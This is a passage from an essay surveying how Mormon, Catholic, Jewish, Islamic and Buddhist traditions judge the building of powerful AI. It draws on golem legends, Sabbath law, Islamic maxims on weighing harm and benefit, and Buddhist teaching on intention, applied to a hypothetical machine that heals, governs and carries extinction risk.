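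The Mormon Transhumanist Association's *God, Humanity, and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from a closer relation between God and humanity than most Christians accept. In Mormon theology, God has a body and relates to people as a parent to children, and eventually as a creator to fellow creators. On this view, since children normally grow up to do what their parents do, making new minds might be part of growing up, and the charge of playing God loses most of its force.

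Peters takes a more cautious position. In *Technological Salvation?*, he writes that created co-creators are "enjoined by God" to use science and technology for God's purposes, and that even transhumanist technology can be a tool for serving the world. But in *Will Superintelligence Lead to Spiritual Enhancement?*, he recommends that Christians board the transhumanist train and then get off. He also notes that the theologian Celia Deane-Drummond is warier than he is of sliding from enhancement into transhumanism. Her worry is reasonable, since each improvement can make the next seem like a small step, and Christians who intend to stop partway need to decide where before they start.

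The argument for a duty to take part is strongest for healing. Jesus told the story of a Samaritan who helped a wounded traveller after a priest and a Levite had passed him by. If a machine could cure leukaemia, a Christian who refused to build it might resemble the priest. But the Samaritan used his own oil, wine and money, and did not risk the lives of everyone else on the road. A duty to heal can't justify risking people's lives without their consent, at least for Christians who accept that they may not do evil so that good may come. If the machine is certain to be safe, this objection fails, and the duty to build the part that heals seems hard to deny.

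In paragraphs 115 to 120, Leo answers transhumanism by defending human limits. He thinks they are part of being human and that it is a mistake to treat them simply as defects for engineers to remove. A transhumanist will reply that doctors remove limits all the time. Two centuries ago, parents everywhere expected to lose some of their children, and hardly anyone now thinks vaccines made families less human. Bostrom and Ord would add that anyone who defends the present human lifespan should explain why a shorter one would be worse.

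Leo can accept all of this if he objects to the hope of leaving humanity behind, not to the wish to cure the sick. Christians also believe that death is not the end, but they expect eternal life as a gift from God, which no laboratory could provide. A scientist who develops a drug to slow ageing need not be trying to replace that hope. Fedorov came much closer to doing so, because he made the resurrection a task for scientists.

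The claim that nothing should surpass humanity is harder to defend on Christian grounds. Christians have traditionally believed in angels, and Thomas Aquinas thought angels were far more intelligent than people, but he did not conclude that people had less dignity as a result. If human worth comes from God's love, a more intelligent machine can't take it away. Leo therefore has a better objection to machines that rule people, or take over responsibilities people ought to keep, than to machines that are only more intelligent than people.

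## How do Jewish, Islamic and Buddhist ethics treat the question?

Christians who fear playing God often regard making a mind as the clearest example. Jews have told stories for well over a thousand years about rabbis who made something close to a mind, and in the oldest of these stories nobody accuses the rabbi of doing wrong. Jewish and Muslim jurists and Buddhist teachers also have old rules about when people may do something dangerous or normally forbidden for the sake of a good result. Jurists and teachers within each tradition disagree about these rules, and no single author speaks for any of the three.

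### The golem

The Talmud is a collection of Jewish law and stories that rabbis in Babylonia compiled by about the sixth century. In a passage quoted in Sefaria's *Artificial Intelligence*, the rabbi Rava says that righteous people could create a world if they wished. He makes a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man, gets no reply, and tells him to return to his dust. Sefaria's *Golems, Gender, and Magic* adds the next lines, about two rabbis who studied a mystical book every Friday, made a calf and ate it in honour of the Sabbath. A few pages later in the Talmud, another rabbi cites the calf as an example of magic that Jewish law fully permits.

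Later Jews called a man made in this way a golem. In the late seventeenth century Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, known as the Chacham Tzvi, asked whether a golem could be one of the ten men needed for public prayer. Rabbi Gil Student explains Ashkenazi's reasoning in The Jewish Link's *AI, Golem and Not-So-Silly Questions* (2025). The rabbis taught that the deeds of the righteous are like their children, so a righteous man's golem might count as his child. But Zeira destroyed Rava's man, which he would not have done if that were murder, so Ashkenazi concluded that a golem does not count toward the ten.

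Halpern writes in *Of Monsters and Minyans* that this ruling later became a starting point for debates about robots, clones and embryos. Student doubts that it is a strong enough basis for these debates, because it relies on stories that nobody has to take literally. He also thinks it would be absurd to conclude that people may do whatever they like to such beings. He suggests that an artificial being that can reason might be bound by the basic laws against murder and theft, and that people might be forbidden to harm it.

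The question has become harder since Zeira's day. Shmuel Edels, a seventeenth-century Polish rabbi, argued that a golem isn't a person because it can't speak, but a chatbot would pass that test. Other rabbis said that a golem lacks a soul, and talking to a machine can't show whether it has one. The golem rulings therefore don't firmly settle whether the team's machine might be a slave.

Some of the later stories are much more hostile to making golems. In one, the prophet Jeremiah rebukes Ben Sira for having made a golem. When Ben Sira asks what he can do now that it exists, Jeremiah tells him to recite in reverse the letters he used to make it, and the golem turns back into dust. In a medieval version excerpted in Sefaria's *Middle Age Golem*, the two make a man after three years of study, and he has the Hebrew word for "truth" on his forehead. The man asks them to rub out one letter, which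 leaves the word for "dead", and never to make another man, in case people fall into idolatry. He works perfectly and has harmed nobody, but his reason is a prediction about what people will do, so this is contingent refusal.

Other writers take the golem as a lesson about control. In a family story, an ancestor of Ashkenazi's made a golem, began to fear that it would destroy the world, and tore away the divine name that gave it life, but the golem scratched his face in the process. An essay in the Jewish journal Sapir (2023) argues that a golem is dangerous from the start because its maker has to use God's name, which nobody can control. Jewish News' *Leap of faith* draws a milder lesson from the legend of Rabbi Judah Loew of Prague, who stopped his violent golem because he had given it an off switch. The Sapir essay's argument would rule out every golem, while that of *Leap of faith* would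 rule out only badly designed ones. Neither gives a reason to refuse a golem that everyone knew to be safe.

### Soloveitchik's two Adams

Joseph Soloveitchik (1903–1993), the leading thinker of modern Orthodox Judaism in America, wrote about technology in *The Lonely Man of Faith* (1965). Genesis describes the creation of humans twice, and he read the two accounts as describing two sides of every person.

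In the first chapter of Genesis, God makes Adam in his own image and tells him to fill the earth and subdue it. This Adam wants to know how the world works so that he can control it. Soloveitchik approves of this Adam because he thinks people gain dignity by building hospitals and finding cures, and that there is no dignity in dying helplessly of a plague. In the second chapter, God forms Adam from dust and puts him alone in a garden. This Adam asks why the world exists. He escapes his loneliness only by admitting that he isn't self-sufficient and giving up part of himself to another person and to God.

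Soloveitchik thought that God wants everyone to be both Adams, and that nobody can fully reconcile them. He worried that modern people's success at mastering the world had convinced them that they needed nothing else.

On this view, the team should build the half of its machine that cures disease. Soloveitchik's limit on mastery applies to people's attitudes and doesn't rule out any particular device. He would worry about people who had perfect health and no idea what they were missing, but he is unlikely to have told them to stay ill. He gives believers a reason to doubt that health and good government make a future good. Like the other losses within a good outcome, this is an objection to the outcome.

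The QOSHE column *The Illusion of Algor-Ethics* (2026) reports that Rabbi Mark Dratch thinks the Vatican's recent work on AI and human dignity borrows heavily from this book. The two are similar, but readers of the same chapters of Genesis can reach similar conclusions independently, and Pope Leo built his own contrast on Babel and Nehemiah.

### Stopping work that is good

The Sabbath is a better example of refusing something without expecting it to turn out badly. From Friday evening until Saturday night, Jewish law forbids 39 kinds of work, including writing, building and lighting a fire. Jews may do these on the other six days, so the objection can't be that the work is harmful. The rabbis derived the list from the construction of the Tabernacle, the tent in which the Israelites worshipped in the desert. In Exodus, God's command to rest interrupts his instructions for building it. Even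 work on God's sanctuary had to stop on the Sabbath, although the tent would have been just as good if the builders had carried on.

Sabbath observance is principled refusal, but it lasts for a day and gives way when someone's life is in danger. The Talmud explains that one should break one Sabbath for a sick person so that he can keep many more. Nobody could use the Sabbath to justify 62 million deaths a year, and a hospital could run the team's medical machine every day, including the Sabbath.

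The Sabbath offers a stronger argument against machine government. Rabbi Abraham Joshua Heschel argued in *The Sabbath* (1951) that people should gain some independence from technology without renouncing it. If citizens had to switch off the governing machine one day a week and manage public affairs themselves, they would soon find out whether they still could. A machine that nobody could switch off would fail this test even if it governed well.

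But Jewish law may not demand as much as Heschel's ideal. In ancient times, the followers of Shammai held that people may not start a job on Friday that will continue by itself on the Sabbath, such as soaking dyes or setting a trap. The followers of Hillel allowed it, and their view became law, which is why many observant Jews now put their lights on timers. Nevins (2019), in *Halakhic Responses to Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Machines*, asks whether Jews are liable for Sabbath work that autonomous machines do on their behalf. If people only have to stop giving orders, a machine could run the country every Saturday, and they would keep the Sabbath without becoming any less dependent on the machine.

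Nevins also gives an argument for building the technology. In an opinion that a committee of Conservative rabbis approved by 18 votes to none, he notes that driver error causes about 90% of the more than 30,000 road deaths in the United States each year. He suggests, without ruling on it, that using autonomous systems might become "arguably mandatory" if they came to behave with more moral consistency than people. Since saving life overrides nearly everything else in Jewish law, the argument would be far stronger for a machine that was certain to cure leukaemia.

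In Jewish law, saving a life overrides nearly every other rule, but the Talmud says that Jews should die rather than commit murder, idolatry or certain sexual offences. A man told a rabbi that the governor of his town had ordered him to kill someone or die himself. The rabbi told him to refuse, and asked how he knew that his own blood was redder than the other man's. In another early text, attackers threaten to kill a whole group of travellers unless the group hands over any one member to be killed. The rabbis rule that they should all die instead, so the constraint holds even when breaking it would save everyone but one.

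The rabbis were much more lenient about patients who risk their own lives. The Talmud allows someone who will certainly die soon to accept treatment from a healer who might kill him, because the little time he could lose hardly matters compared with a chance of recovery. Later authorities disagree about how slim that chance may be. The Talmud's ruling supports Bostrom's comparison with surgery, but only for dying patients who risk their own lives.

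### How Muslim jurists weigh benefit and harm

In May 2025 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists that advises Muslim countries, ruled that people may develop and use AI by default. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attaches six conditions, including that the purpose must be lawful, the system must preserve people's rights and freedoms, and it must not threaten anyone's security. A machine that might kill everyone would fail the security condition.

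Under a maxim of Islamic law, things are permissible unless there is evidence against them. Kamali explains in *Qawa'id al-Fiqh* that jurists drew hundreds of these short rules from earlier rulings. According to several of them, people must remove harm, but not by causing another harm, and may accept harm to a few to prevent a wider harm. Necessity makes unlawful things lawful, but only as far as needed. So jurists allow people to demolish a house to stop a fire from spreading, or to throw cargo off an overloaded ship to save the passengers.

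These rules serve *maslaha*, or public benefit, which jurists traditionally explain by listing what Islamic law protects: religion, life, intellect, family lineage and property. One well-known maxim is that preventing harm comes before securing benefit. *Toward an Islamic Ethics and Fiqh of Artificial Intelligence* (AbuTaleb, Alkiek and colleagues, 2026) applies it strictly. If an AI system would improve children's education but might also expose them to harmful content, the paper would give priority to preventing the harm.

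Taken literally, the maxim would rule out most surgery. Mugtama's *Weighing Benefits and Harms for Sound Decision-Making*, which cites the thirteenth-century jurist Izz al-Din Ibn Abd al-Salam, uses it only as a tie-breaker. A benefit that outweighs the harm should take priority, and preventing harm comes first when the two are equal. This reading better fits the Quran's verse on wine and gambling, which AbuTaleb and colleagues themselves treat as the model for such cases. The verse says that both have some benefit but that their sin is greater, a comparison that would be unnecessary if preventing harm always came first.

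The American jurist al-Haj (2025) excludes some acts from any weighing of harms and benefits in *Weighing Between Evils and Goods*, which comments on a chapter by Ibn Taymiyya (d. 1328). He says that Muslims may lie or drink wine to avoid a greater harm, but may not commit murder or rape even under duress, and that nobody may save himself by sacrificing someone else. He also denies that weighing benefits makes Islamic ethics utilitarian, because human reason can't rank every good without revelation and the goods of the next life count for more than those of this one. A superintelligence that cured everyone but led them away from faith would therefore have a bad outcome by his standards.

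The theologian al-Ghazali (1058–1111) asked when necessity permits killing innocent people. He thought that passengers on a sinking ship may not throw one person overboard to save the rest, even by drawing lots. He judged differently a case in which an invading army advances behind a screen of Muslim prisoners and, if the defenders don't shoot, will conquer the country and then kill the prisoners too. He thought the defenders could shoot, provided that the need was vital, the benefit certain and the whole community at stake. This is an early and demanding form of threshold deontology. Bostrom would point out that the prisoners die whatever the defenders do. But the prisoners have only days to live, and a builder who is taking a gamble can't be certain of the benefit.

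### Working the team's machine through the rules

Suppose the team's machine has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. No Quranic verse or saying of the Prophet forbids building an intelligent machine, so a jurist would start by presuming that the team may build it.

The jurist would then ask what building it would lead to. "Blocking the means" is the principle that people may not do something otherwise lawful if it leads to something unlawful. *The Tenth Source* explains that jurists judge the act by its results, so good intentions don't excuse it. The fourteenth-century jurist al-Shatibi graded such acts by how likely the harm is. Nobody may dig a well just outside a dark doorway, where someone is sure to fall in, or sell weapons during a civil war, when they will probably be used for wrong. People may dig a well where hardly anyone walks, or grow grapes, although somebody might make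 wine from them.

Jurists disagree about acts that often lead to harm, though not in most cases, such as sales on credit that can disguise a loan at interest. Malik, Abu Hanifa and al-Shafi'i each founded one of the four main Sunni schools of law. Malik forbade these acts, while the other two allowed them. Carr, in *Does the Shafi'i school use Sadd al-Dharia' as a source of law?*, says that al-Shafi'i's school doesn't accept blocking the means as a source of law, because al-Shafi'i thought it wrong to condemn a lawful act on mere suspicion of what might follow.

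A one-in-ten chance of harm falls between rare and probable, so Malik's followers would have grounds to forbid the machine, while al-Shafi'i's would need some other reason for doing so. But these grades measure only how likely a harm is, so a well that might kill one neighbour would get the same grade as a machine that was equally likely to kill eight billion people.

The jurist therefore also has to weigh the harms. A one-in-ten chance of killing eight billion people means 800 million expected deaths, or about 13 years of deaths at the present rate. Someone who counted only deaths could accept the gamble if refusing it would delay the cures by much longer than that. But extinction would also destroy religion, family and everything else that the law protects, so a jurist would find it very hard to call extinction the lesser harm. The judgment also depends on how the jurist describes the choice.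 Disease is a harm that people must remove, but a cure that nobody has yet looks more like a benefit, and the maxim ranks benefits lower.

If the machine is certain to be safe, there are no harmful results to block, and the medical half easily passes. Building it might even be a duty, because *The Tenth Source* also describes a principle of "facilitating" means, by which anything needed to fulfil an obligation becomes obligatory too. The Muslim community must make sure that essential crafts exist, but no particular person has to practise them if enough others do. An engineer could therefore turn down the job without doing wrong, because someone else would do it and the cure would arrive anyway. The older chemist told George that he might as well accept for the same reason.

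The governing half is less certain to pass. Muslims traditionally describe human beings as God's stewards on earth, and AbuTaleb and colleagues quote the Prophet's saying that everyone is a shepherd, responsible for his flock. Like the Vatican, they think only people can be morally responsible. If that is right, a machine can help a ruler, but it can't take over the ruler's duty to answer to God.

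### Who may issue a fatwa?

AbuTaleb and colleagues test their method on AI systems that issue fatwas, which are legal opinions answering a believer's question. They take the benefits seriously because there are too few scholars for about 1.9 billion Muslims, and many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise get no guidance. They conclude that AI may pass on settled rulings and help scholars with research, but must not apply the law to someone's situation on its own.

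Several of their reasons would disappear as the systems improved. In 2024, for example, AI tools for lawyers made things up in 17 to 34% of their answers, and the paper acknowledges that newer models are far more reliable. But even if a model never made a mistake, one reason would remain, which is that a scholar forms an intention, can explain how he reached a ruling, and is liable for it before God and the community. This reason is principled but not decisive. AbuTaleb and colleagues hold developers responsible for the harm their systems do, and it isn't obvious why a panel of scholars couldn't take responsibility for a model's fatwas in the same way.

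They conclude that the question about AI is "not whether to engage, but how and on whose terms". Muslim governments seem to agree. In March 2025, fifty-three countries approved ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026). Razzaq (2026) likewise finds that Islamic ethics permits beneficial uses of AI but sets firm limits where AI undermines justice, dignity or human agency.

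Chaudhary (2024), in *The Future and the Artificial*, objects to asking what a good future with AI would look like, because he thinks the question already assumes that AI is coming and lets people negotiate only the terms of their surrender. He thinks a good future preserves "the option to say no" for individuals and whole communities, without any disadvantage to those who refuse. He compares AI engineers to Pharaoh's sorcerers, who made ropes look like living snakes, and says that companies melt down humanity's art and writing as the Israelites melted down their gold for the calf.

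The comparison with sorcerers is weak, because their snakes were an illusion and AI systems do solve hard problems. But the option to refuse is worth having however impressive the machines are. Individuals can refuse a medicine but not a government, so a community could keep that option only by staying outside the machine's rule.

### Altering God's creation

In the Quran, Satan vows to make people change what God has created, and another verse says there should be no change in God's creation. Some early commentators took this to mean changing the body, and applied it to castration and tattooing. Others took it to mean changing the religion for which God made people. After scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, an Egyptian mufti blamed Lucifer and a Saudi mufti called for the deaths of those responsible, according to headlines from that March quoted in Sekaleshfar (2010).

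The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Human Cloning* (1997) denies that cloning is creation, even in part, and so does not accuse scientists of rivalling God. It allows cloning plants, animals and microbes, but bans cloning people because of the harm to human dignity, parenthood and the family. It also in effect rejects Gabor's law, saying that nobody may apply a discovery "just because such an application is technically possible".

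The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Human Genome and Future Bioengineering* (2019) permits doctors to use gene editing to prevent or treat disease if it is safe, but not for enhancement. The jurists also prohibited mitochondrial transfer, which uses part of a healthy woman's egg so that another woman won't pass on a serious illness. They objected that it might cause an incurable disease and that it would confuse the child's kinship. The first objection depends on the medical risk, but the second would stand even if every child were healthy, which makes it one of the clearest examples of a religious authority refusing a technology on principle. The prohibition also denies some women a way to protect their children from the illness, and parents who have buried a child may find it hard to see why mitochondria, which carry only 37 of a person's roughly 20,000 genes, should matter so much.

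These considerations would weigh heavily against using superintelligence to redesign people, but they give little reason to refuse a machine that leaves human bodies and families as they are.

### Intention and right livelihood

In an early Buddhist text, the Buddha tells his monks that karma, the deliberate action that shapes a person's future, is intention. Actions go wrong when they come from greed, hatred or delusion. *Artificial Intelligence and the Erosion of Human Morality* (2026) applies this idea to AI, arguing that it has no moral responsibility of its own and only multiplies human intentions. On this view, it could be wrong for one team to build a machine and right for another team with different intentions to build an identical one.

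This gives an answer to the problem of moral luck. The teams on the two islands had the same intentions, so neither has worse karma because of how its microbe behaved. Buddhist commentators do give results some weight, since they hold that someone breaks the rule against killing only if the victim dies. One objection is that kind people can be reckless. A Buddhist can reply that delusion includes wishful thinking, so a team that underestimates the risk because it wants so badly to cure the sick is acting badly even before anyone knows the outcome.

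Users' intentions matter too. *A Buddhist Perspective on AI*, an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, says AI has great promise but objects to businesses that use it to capture people's attention, because people who can't direct their own attention can't freely form intentions. That makes it hard to tell choice from compulsion. If that is right, how much people use a company's AI doesn't prove that they consented to it.

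Right livelihood, one of the eight parts of the Buddhist path, concerns how people earn a living. Another early text lists five trades that lay followers should avoid: weapons, living beings, meat, intoxicants and poisons. The list makes no exception for someone who would sell fewer weapons than a rival, so George would have to refuse, and would probably break two of the rules if he didn't. It would also exclude work on autonomous weapons, even ones that killed fewer civilians than soldiers do. It does not exclude selling a machine that cures disease, though it might if the machine were itself a living being.

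Some Buddhists read right livelihood more broadly. An article from the MGH Institute of Health Professions describes it as a warning against earning a living through any harm or exploitation. This reading covers far more of what AI companies do, but it makes the rule depend on effects, so the rule would no longer give anyone a reason to refuse work that did only good.

### The duty to relieve suffering

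Buddhists also have a strong reason to build transformative technology. In the Mahayana tradition, which predominates in East Asia and Tibet, a bodhisattva vows to free all beings from suffering. Buddhists think medicine can't do this by itself, because suffering comes from craving, and healthy people crave things too. But the Buddha nursed a sick monk whom the other monks had neglected, and told them that whoever wanted to look after the Buddha should look after the sick.

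In one Mahayana text, a ship's captain learns that a robber on board plans to murder the other 500 passengers. He kills the robber out of compassion, to save the passengers and to spare the robber the karma of mass murder, and is willing to go to hell for it. Many Buddhists in the Theravada tradition, which predominates in Sri Lanka and much of South-East Asia, would reject this reasoning because their classical psychology holds that nobody can kill intentionally without some hatred in the mind at that moment.

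Even those who admire the captain can't easily use his example to defend a gamble with everyone's lives. He knew what would happen, killed only the man who was about to commit the murders, and expected to suffer for it himself. Builders who launched a dangerous machine would be guessing at the outcome, and innocent people would suffer if they guessed wrong.

Recent Buddhist discussions of AI are mostly about using it well. In October 2025 the Dalai Lama hosted more than 120 scientists, academics and policymakers for a dialogue on AI's risks and its power to relieve suffering, according to Public Square Magazine's *The Soul Beyond the Algorithm*. Three months earlier, AI researchers and Buddhist scholars had met in San Francisco to ask how compassion and non-harming could guide AI's development, according to 84000's *Bridging Buddhist Wisdom and AI Ethics*. Travagnin (2026) observes in *Should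 Buddhists Understand AI as "Upāya" or "Kalyāṇamitra"?* that Buddhists have mostly used AI and have put far less effort into shaping it. A contributor to the magazine Tricycle calls AI a double-edged sword, citing better diagnosis of disease and autonomous weapons.

### Where the traditions part

Suppose a company builds a perfectly safe cure for leukaemia purely out of greed. A Muslim jurist would probably permit it. *The Tenth Source* describes a similar case, in which a trader cuts his prices to ruin a competitor. His intention is sinful, but the sales are valid and his customers benefit. A Jewish jurist would care mainly that the cure saves lives. A Buddhist could be just as glad for the patients and still say that the builders had harmed themselves, and might advise an engineer with those motives to find other work.

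Suppose a second company, out of compassion, launches a machine with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. A jurist who was blocking the means wouldn't excuse the company because of its motives. Many Jewish and Muslim jurists would also treat the people it endangered as travellers or passengers whom nobody may sacrifice. But those rules are about choosing someone to die, and jurists in both traditions allow ordinary activities that put other people at small risk. They would have to decide, as Jonas's followers do, how large a risk must be before imposing it is like handing someone over. The Buddhist would ask whether the builders had been honest with themselves about the odds.

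Without the risk, the absolute prohibitions in these traditions don't apply to the medical half of the team's machine. They concern murder, idolatry, weapons and the mixing of family lines, and a cure need not involve any of these. The governing half is harder to accept, because a machine can't be accountable to God for its decisions, and because people who could never switch it off would have lost both the independence Heschel describes and the option to say no that Chaudhary describes.
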